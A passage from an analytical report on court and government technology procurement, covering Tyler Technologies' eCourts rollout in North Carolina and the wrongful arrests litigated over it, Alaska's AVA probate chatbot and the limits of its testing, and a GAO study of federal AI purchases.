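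Alameda County, which includes Oakland, switched its criminal courts to Odyssey in August 2016. Public defenders found dozens of cases in which people had been wrongly arrested, held in jail too long or wrongly told to register as sex offenders. Tyler denied that its software was to blame and complained of "sensational headlines and selected quotes", according to KQED's *Alameda County Court Dispute With Software Vendor Escalates, Could Spark Litigation*. The court blamed its data-entry problems on awkward screens. That November, a state court official said California courts had reported 52 major issues with the product, some of them in its link to the Department of Motor Vehicles, according to Courthouse News. Alameda kept Odyssey for criminal cases but decided against using it for civil, probate and family cases.

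In the same year, prisoners in Shelby County, Tennessee, which includes Memphis, brought a class action against county officials, Tyler and others. They alleged that the move to Odyssey had led to wrongful arrests and late releases. WFAE (2023), a Charlotte radio station, reported that both the county and Tyler settled. The Assembly put the settlement at nearly $5 million.

In Marion County, Indiana, which includes Indianapolis, the sheriff bought jail software that was incompatible with Odyssey. Detainees alleged that the incompatibility kept more than 13,400 people in jail for over 12 hours after a release order or a bond payment. The county settled their class action a few months before North Carolina's first courts went live.

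### North Carolina's eCourts

North Carolina prepared its purchase carefully. The National Center for State Courts helped write a tender with more than 300 pages of requirements, after meetings around the state with clerks, judges, sheriffs and lawyers. The selection committee recommended Tyler but advised the court administration to look into legal claims against the company before committing. A spokesman for the state's courts said Tyler had disclosed the pending litigation in its bid.

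North Carolina's court system signed a ten-year contract with Tyler Technologies in June 2019. Dallas Innovates' *Tyler Technologies Signs $85M 10-Year Deal With North Carolina Judicial System* put the price at almost $85 million. The state later signed another ten-year contract with the company, worth about $14.5 million, for software that issues traffic citations. Together the two contracts come close to the $100 million that lawyers and reporters usually quote for eCourts, the state's name for the whole package.

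Besides Odyssey, the package included eWarrants, a warrant database that Tyler built specially for North Carolina. eWarrants went live across the state in July 2022, more than a year late. Odyssey followed on 13 February 2023 in four early adopter counties: Wake, which includes Raleigh, and the smaller Harnett, Johnston and Lee. When a case ended, Odyssey was supposed to pass the result to eWarrants so that any warrant in the case would lapse.

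The plaintiffs' *Second Amended Complaint* (2024), the fullest complaint in a class action that began in May 2023, describes a warrant that stayed active in eWarrants after Odyssey showed the case as resolved. Police first arrested Timia Chaplin on the warrant after she missed a court date in Wake County. The court dismissed her case on 16 March 2023, but police arrested her on the same warrant on 9 April. About a week later, an officer at a traffic stop checked and told her that it was still active.

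Between the system's launch and 21 April, the court administration logged more than 573 defects, ranging from small configuration mistakes to errors that badly slowed the system. Harnett County closed many of its courtrooms for a week. Internal emails from June describe the accidental deletion of release orders for 179 warrants. The warrants went back to unserved status, so people who had already dealt with them could be arrested again.

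The administration said it had to fix several high-priority defects before expanding further, and it postponed the next county, Mecklenburg, several times. Mecklenburg, which includes Charlotte, went live on 9 October. In the first four days, its jail held about 66 people well after they had met the conditions for release. Some people waited two or three days for a release that would previously have taken two to four hours. From 13 October, Tyler sent a daily list of records that had failed to pass between Odyssey and eWarrants, and clerks and magistrates corrected them by hand. This workaround let staff see the failures, whereas court staff in England could not see that notifications had gone unsent. If the list had existed on the first day, clerks could have caught many of the late releases within hours.

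### Testing the supplier's answer

In April 2025 Tyler told the court that the system "works as designed" and that, as a mere vendor, it could not be responsible for how customers used its product, according to Law360's *CHAPLIN et al v. ROWE et al*. The defendants in general attributed many of the problems to human error. A sheriff had already argued that most of the claims concerned state officials and the company.

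Nobody tested the plaintiffs' accounts at a trial, but the accounts are detailed enough to show where each error probably arose.

| Plaintiff | Error in the record | Consequence | Probable origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timia Chaplin | Warrant stayed active after the court dismissed her case | Second arrest, 24 days after the dismissal | Link between Odyssey and eWarrants |
| Sarah Fields | Release order did not reach the jail in time | Held about 25 hours too long | Same link, in Mecklenburg's first days |
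| Rotesha McNeil | Warrant stayed active after a judge struck it out in September 2022 | About five hours in custody in May 2023 | Probably a clerk's omission, before Odyssey went live |
| Messiejah Bradley | Dismissed case marked as a missed hearing | About five hours in custody | Wrong entry by a clerk, or a software fault |
| Dennis Lassiter | A warrant from 2001 reappeared, and a hearing he attended was marked as missed | More than 36 hours in jail | Transfer of old data, plus a wrong entry |
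| Paulino Castellanos | Staff scanned his file and then could not find it | Five days before he could ask for a lower bond | Scanning of files before go-live |

Tyler's answer has some support. Odyssey was not yet running in Wake County when the judge struck out McNeil's warrant, so a failed transfer from Odyssey cannot have been the original cause. A county employee apologised to her and said the warrant should have been recalled from the electronic system. A few days later the county's clerk of court offered $300 to settle all her claims. The hearings wrongly marked as missed may also have been clerks' mistakes, but the clerks had just changed systems, and a confusing screen makes such mistakes more likely.

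The answer fails for Chaplin and for the late releases in Mecklenburg, because Tyler supplied both Odyssey and eWarrants under one contract and could not blame another company's system for the link between them. Tyler also knew that the link was failing, since it sent its customer a daily list of failed transfers. Tyler has a stronger defence in Marion County, where the sheriff chose the incompatible jail software.

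The supplier can also point out that the complaint lists troubled rollouts in seven counties outside North Carolina, fewer than 1 per cent of the 1,000 or more that had Odyssey by 2019. Seven is an undercount, because a few extra hours in jail rarely lead to a lawsuit or a news story, and in many places nobody keeps a tally. The seven counties are in four states and had different staff, yet several had the same problem of court records not reaching the jail. Any new court system may be at risk of this, as the Common Platform was. If so, a company that had installed the product in 1,000 counties was better placed than any single buyer to foresee it.

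### Who answered for the errors

The state's lawyers argued that holding someone on a warrant that looks valid does not by itself breach the constitution, even if it later turns out that the warrant had already been served or recalled. That argument would protect an officer who relies on a wrong entry in the database. Carolina Journal's *Judge allows eCourts lawsuit to proceed against vendor, Mecklenburg sheriff* also reports that the plaintiffs dropped the court administrators, the clerks and one sheriff from the suit in May 2024. According to The Assembly, a state Supreme Court ruling had extended immunity to clerks.

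On 31 March 2025 the federal judge, William Osteen, dismissed the claims against Wake County's sheriff, who had statutory immunity for alleged negligence in executing warrants. The case continued against Tyler and Mecklenburg's sheriff, Garry McFadden. Osteen held that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Tyler owed them a duty of care and had breached it, and that the company should have foreseen the harm, given what had happened in other counties. Insurance Journal (2025) summarised the alleged breach as a failure to ensure that the software worked and was free of defects that led to unlawful arrests and detentions. Osteen stressed that his finding on the duty of care was preliminary and could change as the case went on.

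The lawsuit never reached that stage. The two sides spent months arguing over evidence, and the plaintiffs complained that Tyler had produced almost nothing for five months and then hundreds of thousands of documents at the last minute. By June 2026 they were finalising a settlement, though a lawyer for Tyler told The Assembly that the claims had no merit. *The eCourts Legal Saga May Be Over* (Hewlett, 2026) reports that the court's docket recorded an agreement in September, subject to a judge's approval. Tyler admitted no wrongdoing but will create a fund for people who were wrongfully arrested or detained, potentially hundreds of them, according to *The Company That Built eCourts Will Pay North Carolinians for Problems* (Hewlett, 2026). The claims against McFadden were still pending in June.

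The plaintiffs' claims against Tyler advanced further than their claims against most of the public officials. This is unusual for a software supplier and probably strengthens a court's position in negotiations with suppliers. But the case settled before any court decided whether a company owes a duty of care to the people whose records its software handles.

### What a court signs

California came to depend on Deloitte gradually, through contract amendments, but with a packaged product much of the dependence is in the first contract. The Superior Court in San Mateo County, California, signed a new contract when it moved its Tyler software from its own machines to Tyler's hosting service. Under Tyler Technologies' *Software as a Service Agreement*, the court owns its data, and Tyler owns the software, including custom changes and interfaces, and anything else it develops under the agreement.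 A court that pays for an addition therefore cannot take it to another supplier. The court may use the system only while it subscribes, and Tyler need not supply a copy. The older agreements ended once the hosted version was ready for live use.

Tyler warrants that the software "will perform without Defects", and North Carolina's contract contained the same promise. San Mateo's contract defines a defect as a failure to conform substantially to the functions described in Tyler's written proposal or, without one, its documentation. Functions added later must conform to the documentation at the time. Tyler must use "all reasonable efforts" to fix defects. A system could therefore satisfy the warranty and still leave a cancelled warrant active if nobody had described that link in enough detail.

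Other terms limit what the court can do for itself:

- It needs Tyler's written consent, which Tyler may not unreasonably withhold, before it shows the software to an outside consultant. That would include a firm doing independent verification and validation.
- It must keep to supported releases or lose its warranty and support.
- Tyler updates the software for changes in state law, but for county customers the hours are capped. If all of Tyler's hosted customers in a state paid $10 million a year between them, the cap of 8 per cent would buy $800,000 of work at Tyler's rates, and the customers would pay for any more.
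- After a data centre failure, Tyler has 24 hours to restore service and may lose up to 24 hours of data. The court then has to check the data and confirm that the interfaces work.

For a criminal court, the last of these could mean re-entering a day's release orders while people wait in jail.

A larger buyer can get better terms. The Texas Office of Court Administration's *Master Services Agreement*, which covers small counties, requires Tyler to return a county's data free of charge within five business days, in a format the county reasonably requests. The office can recover money if Tyler misses its service levels. The first term ran until 31 August 2026, with up to two two-year extensions, each of which needs Tyler's written consent. An older contract for electronic filing was stronger on price, allowing up to four extra years at the same price and on the same terms, though Tyler had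 to agree to those too (Texas Office of Court Administration, 2012).

A smaller buyer can sometimes bargain too. Williamson County (2025), also in Texas, secured the right to end a consulting contract for any reason on 60 days' notice, although a consulting contract is much easier to leave than the system that holds the county's cases.

Limits on liability are harder to compare. The Texas agreement has a general indemnity, in which Tyler agrees to cover certain losses, and a clause limiting liability. Such clauses divide losses between the buyer and the supplier. People jailed because of a fault did not sign either contract, which is why the North Carolina plaintiffs sued for negligence.

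### The cost of leaving

North Carolina's published dates allow a rough estimate of how long switching suppliers would take. The state issued its tender in August 2018 and planned to bring in the last of its 100 counties by the end of 2025, about seven years and four months later. If the ten-year contract runs from signing, it ends in June 2029. To have another system in every county by then, at the same pace, the state would have had to issue a new tender in February 2022, a year before any of its courts used Odyssey. Even a programme twice as fast would have had to begin in October 2025, before the last counties were due to join.

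The state would also have to pay for two systems at once during a changeover. The contract price averages $8.5 million a year, and the first rollout took almost three years from the first county to the last. Paying Tyler in full through a changeover of that length would cost about $24 million, or about $12 million if the fees fell steadily as counties left. These sums are between 14 and 28 per cent of the original price. They are probably somewhat high, since part of the $85 million must have paid for installation, but they leave out data conversion, retraining and any fees to get the state's data out. Under ownership terms like San Mateo's, the state would also need a new warrant database. Its later citation contract would still have time to run.

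A five-day deadline for returning data, like the one in Texas, is useful, but it addresses only the first few days of a seven-year problem. A state in this position will probably extend its contract, and the supplier will know that when they negotiate the price.

Tyler can also influence when its customers move to its cloud service. Clackamas County, in Oregon, decided to move its justice court there partly because some new features were available only in the cloud. The court uses a Tyler product other than Odyssey, at $117,900 a year for three years. Its staff expected better security and less maintenance, and noted that the move matched Tyler's future direction.

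### Where the packaged product worked

Even so, California's alternative to a packaged product was a system that cost well over half a billion dollars and that no court used. Buyers of a packaged product can visit a court that already uses it before they sign. Tyler Technologies says that Mendocino County's superior court, a small court in northern California, went live with Odyssey on time and on budget during the pandemic, with Tyler's staff working remotely. Customers also share the cost of upgrades. San Mateo's contract includes general releases at no extra charge, and small counties like those in the Texas agreement could hardly afford their own programmers.

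The largest success is in Texas, where courts in all 254 counties adopted Tyler Technologies' electronic filing service within two years of its first launch in June 2013. Tyler called the rollout a model for other states. That is the company's own assessment, but the rollout was impressively fast compared with North Carolina's. Electronic filing is an easier job, though, because it delivers documents to a clerk, and jails don't rely on it to know whom to release.

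Much of the trouble in North Carolina came from eWarrants. Tyler had built it for that state alone, so its link to Odyssey was also new. 18F's warning about customising packaged software fits this case, although the state could hardly have avoided some customisation because it needed a warrant database that suited its own law.

Stopping the rollout would also have had risks. When the state's district attorneys called for a pause in 2024, Ryan Boyce, the director of the court administration, replied that the old mainframes used "1959 technology" and grew riskier every day. By spring 2025, 62 counties were using eCourts. The Assembly found few recent public complaints, though lawyers in Guilford County said the system still slowed their work.

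### AI in the next release

In June 2026 Tyler created a senior post for AI, and GovTech's *Tyler Creates New AI and Transactions Leadership Roles* (2026) noted that the company expected AI to play a big role in its growth. Contracts like San Mateo's already let Tyler add functions in an ordinary release, require the court to keep up with supported releases, and use Tyler's own documentation as the standard for judging whether a new function is defective. A court could therefore acquire an AI feature, such as one that sorts incoming filings, without a tender or an acceptance test. Tyler may well prefer to sell such features separately, in which case the court would at least have to sign an order.

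San Mateo's contract also lets Tyler use the court's data, with identities removed, for "demonstrative or training purposes". In a case management contract, "training" most naturally means training people. A court that adds AI would want the contract to specify whether the term also covers training a model, because the facts of a case can identify people even after their names are removed.

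## Alaska: a probate chatbot built on a general AI model

Courts can also commission their own AI tools, as the Alaska Court System did with the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA), a chatbot that answers the public's questions about probate. The project was far smaller than the case management programmes, and its known errors all turned up in testing. Testing took up most of the project, and the team has discussed it openly. Much of the detail comes from NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026), which quotes court staff, a consultant and the developer and was published shortly before the launch.

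### A cheaper kind of helpline

Relatives of someone who has died may need a court case before they can sell a house or put a car in their own name. They have to work out which type of case to open, which forms to file and which debts to pay first, often without a lawyer. Getting to a courthouse can also be hard, since most of Alaska's 38 court locations are off the road system, according to the chief justice's annual speech to legislators (Carney, 2026, *State of the Judiciary Address*).

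Alaska's court employees already ran a free helpline for family law. Stacey Marz, the court system's administrative director, wanted AVA to be a low-cost version of it for probate. People would describe their situation as they would to a human facilitator and get similar help.

The National Center for State Courts provided the first grant and a consultant, Aubrie Souza. LawDroid, a small legal technology company founded by the lawyer Tom Martin, built the chatbot on a general language model from a large AI developer. The court supplied the legal content and the people to check it. Its team consisted of the court administrator, the chief technology officer, a webmaster and two or three staff attorneys, according to Runyon's *Chatbots for justice* (2025).

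### How AVA finds an answer

A general language model can answer probate questions from its training alone. But it learned from text about every American state, and nothing ties its answers to the forms Alaska uses today. Retrieval-augmented generation is the usual remedy. The system looks up relevant passages in a chosen set of documents and passes them to the model with the question. It typically works in four steps:

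1. Before launch, software splits the documents into short passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages on similar subjects get similar numbers.
2. When someone asks a question, the software converts it in the same way and picks the passages whose numbers are closest.
3. It sends those passages to the model with the question and an instruction to answer only from them.
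4. The model writes an answer in plain language, with links to the pages that the passages came from.

The team behind AVA extracted common questions from the court's own material and paired them with approved answers, according to *AI as a Gateway to Justice*, Cyberjustice Laboratory's summary of a February 2025 webinar. AVA can also ask clarifying questions. If someone types "Do I need to go to court?", it asks about the type of probate and the value of the estate before answering.

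The search step can pick the wrong passage, especially when people use different words for the same thing. For example, many Alaskans inherit shares in the corporations that Congress created for Alaska Natives, and the team's test questions call these shares "native stock", "ANC stock" or "BBNC stock". The model can also use material from outside the passages it receives. The instruction to use only those passages is just more text in the model's input, so it makes this less likely but does not prevent it.

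### From three months to more than fifteen

The team expected to finish in three months, but by January 2026 it had spent well over fifteen months. In February 2025, eleven months before the launch, Runyon described AVA as in its final testing phase.

When asked "Where do I get legal help?" during testing, AVA suggested contacting the alumni network of Alaska's law school, but Alaska does not have a law school. Souza said the team had trouble with hallucinations whichever model it used, although AVA was supposed to draw only on its approved material. In early 2025 the team was comparing OpenAI's ChatGPT-4 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5. The team also found that AVA sometimes inferred incorrect legal principles and gave inconsistent answers.

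The invented law school is a fairly harmless mistake, because anyone who looks for the school soon finds that it doesn't exist. A wrong answer about which creditors to pay first is much worse, because relatives could act on it months before anyone noticed the error, and the person in charge of the estate might have to cover the shortfall with their own money.

Early versions of AVA also offered condolences, which annoyed the people who tried it. They told the team they were tired of hearing everybody say sorry for their loss, so the developers removed most of the sympathy. A check for legal accuracy would not have caught this, since the condolences contained no false statement. The team found the problem by validating the chatbot with users, and deserves credit for doing so before launch.

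The team eventually scaled back its goal for the chatbot. Marz told NBC News that the court was no longer confident a chatbot could do what its facilitators do, because some answers were inaccurate or incomplete. An incomplete answer can be as harmful as a false one, and it is harder to assess because the reviewer has to work out what is missing.

On other technology projects, Marz tells staff to release a basic version and improve it later. For AVA she wanted 100 per cent accuracy, since people would act on the answers. That is understandable, but it cannot work as a condition for ending testing, because no finite test can show that a system never makes mistakes. The facilitators presumably make some too, but nobody seems to have asked them the same questions, so it is unclear how much less accurate AVA was than a human adviser.

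### What a clean test can show

The team wrote 91 questions that people might ask about probate. Staff asked AVA each one, recorded the answer and judged whether it was accurate and clear. LawDroid then adjusted the chatbot, and the staff tested it again. Jeannie Sato, the court's director of access to justice services, said the full set took too long to run and mark by hand, so the team cut it to 16 questions. Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers, gives the number as 15, but the short list in Court Leader's *AVA Test Questions* (2026) has 16.

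The cut greatly reduced what a pass could prove. Suppose that a fraction p of AVA's answers are wrong. If the questions are independent of one another, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on the error rate is the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true error rate were higher than this, the test would have had a more than 95 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake. Dividing 3 by the number of questions gives nearly the same figure, except for very small tests.

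The table applies the formula to three sizes of test. The last column assumes that a lawyer needs ten minutes to check an answer. That figure is only an illustration, because the court has not published its own.

| Questions, all answered correctly | Upper limit on error rate | Chance of a perfect score if 1% of answers are wrong | Marking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17% | 85% | 2 hours 40 minutes |
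| 91 | 3% | 40% | 15 hours |
| 299 | 1% | 5% | 50 hours |

A perfect score on 16 questions is therefore compatible with an error rate of up to 17 per cent. With 15 questions the limit is 18 per cent, so it makes little difference which count is right. A single mistake in 16 would raise the limit to about 26 per cent. The team has not published AVA's final score, so 17 per cent is the lowest the limit could be.

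Showing that fewer than 1 per cent of answers are wrong takes at least 299 questions answered without an error. Martin said that under one technical setup, 20 queries cost about 11 cents, so 299 would cost about $1.64. Almost all the expense would be for a lawyer to spend a week or more marking the answers, and the court would have to pay for that again for each model it compared and after each round of changes. Asking each question several times to check whether the answers are consistent would multiply the marking without adding any independent questions.

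The project as a whole had the same balance of costs. Runyon reported that a project like this often takes about 30 per cent of each team member's time at first. If Alaska's five or six people had kept that up for fifteen months, the work would have added up to about two years of one person's time. Runyon's minimum for planning, 30 per cent of one employee's time and 30 per cent of another's for the technical side, would come to nine months of one person's time over the same period. At Martin's rate, 100,000 queries would cost $550.

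### Choosing the questions

The formula assumes that testers draw their questions at random from those people will ask, but Alaska's team chose its 16 by hand. According to Sato, they included some that AVA had got wrong before, some complicated ones and some basic ones that people would probably ask often. Including hard questions could make AVA look worse than it would in ordinary use, while leaving out questions the team did not think of could make it look better.

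A bigger problem is that LawDroid improved AVA's answers using the same questions the team then tested it on. Passing that test shows that the repairs worked, but the error rate on new questions could be much higher.

The questions also overlap. The long list that Court Leader published stops at 89 and contains two pairs of identical questions, one about a father whose estate never went through probate and one about leasing a fishing permit. Several others differ by only a word or two, such as how to sell "my mom's house" and "my dead mom's house". The team may have reworded some on purpose to test whether the search step could handle different wording. But if AVA answers one version correctly, it will probably answer the other correctly too, so the second adds little evidence. If only 75 of the questions are distinct, a perfect score puts the limit at 3.9 per cent instead of 3.3. The short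 list also has a near-duplicate, with one question about which bills to pay first and another about which creditors to pay first.

All 16 questions on the short list are about estates. The long list also includes questions that have little or nothing to do with probate, such as "Can you represent me?", which AVA should refuse, and "My husband hits me", where it should quickly send the person to someone who can help. Neither list includes the question that prompted AVA's answer about the law school. A chatbot is most likely to go beyond its documents on questions at the edge of its subject, because its documents barely cover them. The short list may leave these questions out deliberately, if AVA had been handling them well, but after a change of model nobody could assume that it still did.

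Finally, each test question is only an opening message, whereas AVA is meant to hold a conversation. It asks for details, and its answer depends on the user's replies. Users can misunderstand a follow-up question or leave out a fact that matters. Catching these problems would require testing whole conversations, which take even longer to mark.

The short list is still useful for detecting a large rise in errors. If a new model made AVA wrong on a fifth of such questions, a test of 16 would reveal at least one mistake 97 per cent of the time. If the error rate rose only to 5 per cent, the test would show no mistakes 44 per cent of the time. Questions that AVA once failed suit this purpose because old faults tend to come back. To estimate the error rate, the court would need a separate random sample of questions that LawDroid had never seen.

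### The January launch

AVA went live in January 2026 and is free to use at any hour. According to the Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, it provides only legal information about estates in Alaska. It does not give legal advice, predict case results, file documents or review completed forms. Users must read and accept some information before they start. The court warns that AVA may make mistakes and urges users to check each answer against the pages it links to.

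The links are a better safeguard than most chatbots offered when the project began. They let people catch a false statement if they read the page. They help less with omissions, because someone who doesn't know what a complete answer looks like may stop reading once they have confirmed what AVA wrote. The links may also make people trust the answer without opening the page. According to Runyon, the team found that citations increased users' confidence.

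The court also states without qualification that AVA provides information only from the court's own webpages. AVA was designed to work that way, but in testing it drew on other sources with more than one AI model, and a test of 16 questions could not establish that it had stopped.

The court does not appear to have published figures on how many people use AVA or how often its answers are right. It keeps a transcript of the questions and answers, and says it may work with outside organisations to audit them and publish a report. An audit would solve most of the problems with the original test, because it would use real questions in people's own words, including ones the team never thought of. A lawyer could review a random sample of 300 in about 50 hours, on the assumption above. Reviewers could then look more closely at the conversations in which a mistake would do the most harm.

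The transcripts would be less useful for helping people who had received wrong answers. The court tells users not to give their name, address or financial details, which protects their privacy but leaves the court unable to contact them about a bad answer. By contrast, HMCTS could write to the parties when it found a missing document that might have mattered. Even if a look-back review found every wrong answer, Alaska could do little more than post a correction on its website.

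### Diligence or lowered expectations

Souza defended the delay as "all because of the due diligence that was required to get it right". The State Justice Institute, which funds improvements in American state courts, likewise calls the approach deliberate and standards-driven in *NCSC’s National Leadership on AI in the Courts Draws Major Media Attention*. Marz gave a similar explanation in a webinar. *When courts meet GenAI* (Butler, 2026) says the guidance had to be highly accurate because mistakes could damage someone's legal interests. Futurism's *Court System Says Hallucinating AI System Is Ready to Be Deployed* took a harsher view, that the court could launch only because it had dramatically lowered its expectations.

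Both accounts fit the facts. The court lowered its aim because testing showed that the chatbot could not meet the original one, and a buyer that tests seriously should expect to do this sometimes. California and England had far more evidence of trouble and continued for longer. Waiting was also easier for Alaska because no old system was about to fail, and the court could keep its webpages and human facilitators while it tested.

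Diligence does not explain why the team planned for only three months, however. The team knew from the start that the answers had to be accurate and that lawyers would have to check them. Even a small test, marked by hand and repeated after each change, would have taken up much of that time. The original schedule seems to have covered building the chatbot but left out most of the work of testing it.

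The delay also had a drawback, because people with a probate problem could already ask a general chatbot. Marz's team had tried to write public guidance that sorted uses of AI into traffic-light categories by risk, but gave up because the risk of the same use depended so much on the circumstances. Instead, it trained court staff to talk with the public about AI. Even with a few errors, a cautious chatbot that linked to Alaska's own forms might have served some people better in 2025 than whatever they used in its place.

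The People's Law School, a non-profit organisation in British Columbia, took more risk than Alaska. It launched its chatbot, Beagle+, in early 2024 and kept improving it in use. Legal experts reviewed more than 5,300 of its interactions, nearly 60 times the number of questions on Alaska's long list. Reviewing real conversations gives a much better picture of a chatbot's errors, but users encounter those errors first. Alaska could have gained some of that benefit with less risk by opening AVA to a small group and having a lawyer read every answer the same day.

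### Replacing the model

Martin expects the team to check AVA regularly and to adjust its prompts or its model "as new ones come out and others are retired". The court does not control the timing of these changes because it relies on LawDroid, which relies on the company that supplies the model. A decision by that company can oblige the court to test AVA again. How much notice a buyer gets depends on the contract. The court can reuse its approved answers and test questions with a new model if it has kept its own copies.

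The approved answers need upkeep too. Beagle+ uses software to scan legal websites every night and update its documents automatically. Alaska's question-and-answer pairs take more manual work, according to Cyberjustice Laboratory. When a form or fee changes, someone has to update every answer that mentions it, or AVA will keep giving the old answer with a link to a page that now contradicts it. The benefit of the manual method is that a lawyer has approved each answer.

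Language models have improved a great deal since the team compared its two candidates in early 2025. NBC News noted before the launch that hallucinations had become less common across the industry, and more capable models have come out since. A current model would probably make far fewer mistakes like the invented law school, so Alaska's experience is poor evidence of what a court chatbot can do today. Marz's doubts about matching a human adviser may already be out of date.

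In the Beagle+ team's tests, the chatbot's accuracy rose from 70 per cent with GPT-3.5 to 90 per cent with a newer model. It reached 99 per cent after the developers had also improved the search, filtered the answers and added legal review. The new model therefore cut errors by two-thirds, and the other changes cut the remaining errors by nine-tenths. The Cyberjustice Laboratory's summaries do not give the size of the tests, so the last improvement is especially uncertain. With today's models, developers may have a smaller share of the work to do.

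Better models also make the remaining errors harder to measure. Confirming an error rate below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 correct answers in a row, or 500 hours of marking at ten minutes each. A second model could first compare each answer with its source and send doubtful ones to a lawyer, though the lawyer would also need to mark some that the model had passed. People will probably check the links less often as answers improve, so each mistake is more likely to go unnoticed. No model can supply a deadline that is missing from the court's webpages.

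## United States: thirteen federal AI purchases and the 2025 buying rules

Alaska's court could spend more than a year testing one chatbot because no old system was about to fail. US federal agencies buy far more AI and are under pressure to buy it quickly. GAO's 2026 study describes what some of them gave up for speed. It covers 13 purchases, four at the Department of Defense, four at the Department of Homeland Security, three at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and two at the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for the whole government. The purchases include facial matching at airports, software that assesses veterans' benefit claims, and Maven, a military system that looks for potential targets in imagery. The agencies signed the 44 contracts and agreements for them between September 2018 and February 2025.

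By February 2026 the agencies had retired at least three of the 13. This share is not a failure rate, because ending a weak project early can be the right decision.

### Fast contracts and slow ones

An agency can buy AI by awarding a new contract or by placing an order under an existing one. A new contract lets the agency write its own terms, but senior VA officials told GAO that awarding one can take two years, and that approval alone can take up to a year. They argued that agencies buying at that pace are no longer buying innovation. In a White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia, of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer, similarly blamed slow adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

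The complaint is partly justified. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, reports that Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire one of its Claude models on 30 November. The model's name includes the date 29 September 2025, so it lasted about 14 months. If an agency had begun a two-year purchase of the model on that date, the model would have been retired ten months before the agency signed the contract. But officials said only that a purchase can take two years, and GAO gives no average. An agency can also specify the results it needs instead of naming a model, so that the product can change during the purchase.

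The quicker route is an existing contract, such as GSA's Federal Supply Schedule, a catalogue of approved suppliers with agreed prices. The buyer saves months but has less room to add its own terms. The Defense Department can also use "other transaction agreements", which mostly fall outside the FAR. In July 2025 it awarded these to four leading AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. These agreements suit companies wary of government rules on accounting and intellectual property, but GAO had earlier found that they risk reducing accountability and transparency.

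Sometimes a supplier offers a capability that the agency had not asked for. This saves time because the agency skips defining a need, but the contract may then contain no terms about AI.

Agencies also had to decide whether to buy AI as a product or as a continuing service. GAO found that a service is often the better choice because AI needs regular assessment after delivery. Officials running some of the most sophisticated systems thought the quality of the supplier's service affected results more than the quality of the algorithm did. With a service, however, the supplier decides when the model changes.

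### What the agencies could not do afterwards

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used machine learning to assess damage to buildings from aerial images taken after disasters. It could not share the results with other federal and state bodies because it had not obtained the necessary data rights when it awarded the contract. State officials do much of the work after a disaster, so an assessment they cannot see is much less useful. These rights would probably have cost less before the award, when suppliers were still competing for the work.

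In another purchase, FEMA wanted generative AI to help communities write plans for reducing the harm from future disasters. It could not meet its deadlines with a new contract, so it ordered from the Federal Supply Schedule. Officials told GAO that, as a result, they could not require the supplier to test the planning features after the award in order to improve them. FEMA has since retired both tools. GAO does not give the reasons, so the contract terms may not have been a factor.

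GSA bought software for tracking the maintenance of buildings and equipment, and the supplier included a customer service chatbot that was not in the requirements. GAO describes no harm from the chatbot, but without a requirement GSA had no standard for accepting or rejecting it. Tyler's contracts with American courts would similarly allow the company to add AI features that courts hadn't requested in a routine software release.

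Maven began without well-defined requirements because the Defense Department wanted new capabilities as quickly as possible. Officials found they could not hold suppliers to the weekly deliveries that agile development needed, and they are now adding performance measures before they award the next contracts. Maven could recover from its early contracts because it kept buying and had tested several suppliers' products under small contracts before committing to larger ones. FEMA had less opportunity to correct its terms.

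### Tests, prices and experts

Officials at all five agencies GAO interviewed, including the Department of Commerce, had trouble deciding how to test AI. FEMA learned that its damage model was poor at telling types of dwelling apart. Its officials also expected the model to be less accurate on images from regions unlike those in its training data. A single national accuracy figure would hide that weakness, since a model could be accurate on average but inaccurate in a state just hit by a hurricane.

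GSA was more systematic with USAi, a platform that lets agencies use generative AI models from several companies. It runs the leading models through the same tests over time, partly to find out whether a new version justifies its price, which is often much higher.

Prices were also hard to judge. Suppliers proposed charging the Army about $300,000 per vehicle per year for AI to help crews of its planned XM-30 combat vehicles aim. The Army put the total at more than $500 million a year and rejected the proposal. Officials on another Army project said buyers often budget for training a model but forget the computing power needed to run it for years.

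For USAi, GSA chose to pay for use instead of buying a licence for every employee, because it expected most of them to use it lightly. Usage pricing saves money in that case but makes the bill harder to predict. Costs can also rise when an introductory offer ends. GSA had arranged for agencies to use Anthropic's Claude at $1 per user, an offer due to last until 31 October (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*). On 27 October, GSA announced a 40 per cent discount on usage charges with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). On those terms, an employee whose use would cost $10 a month at list prices would cost the agency $72 a year. That may still be good value, but by then staff will have built their work around the tool.

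All five agencies were also short of data scientists and software engineers. VA officials buying software for benefit claims struggled to write the criteria for choosing a supplier. Staff at Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency reported delays because they could not get enough specialists. The shortage makes the other problems worse, since an agency without experts cannot easily design a test or tell whether a price is reasonable. HMCTS had similar trouble judging its consultants' advice.

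### The lessons nobody wrote down

VA's suicide-risk tool, the SoKat Suicidal Ideation Engine, scanned veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts and was meant to alert crisis responders. VA retired it in January 2023, before it entered production, after deciding that it did not improve enough on existing tools to justify the extra cost. That was a better outcome than in most of the court programmes. But VA kept no record of what it had learned, although it has several other AI purchases for suicide prevention. FEMA also did not record what it knew about its damage model, and it extended its use of the supplier by 12 months before retiring the tool.

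None of the four agencies' policies required staff to record lessons from AI purchases. Officials told GAO they had been left to work out on their own how to buy AI. GAO's only recommendation to each agency was to change its policy so that officials must systematically collect these lessons, including good contract clauses, and send them to a shared collection that GSA manages. All four agreed, and Homeland Security planned to update its guidance by July 2026.

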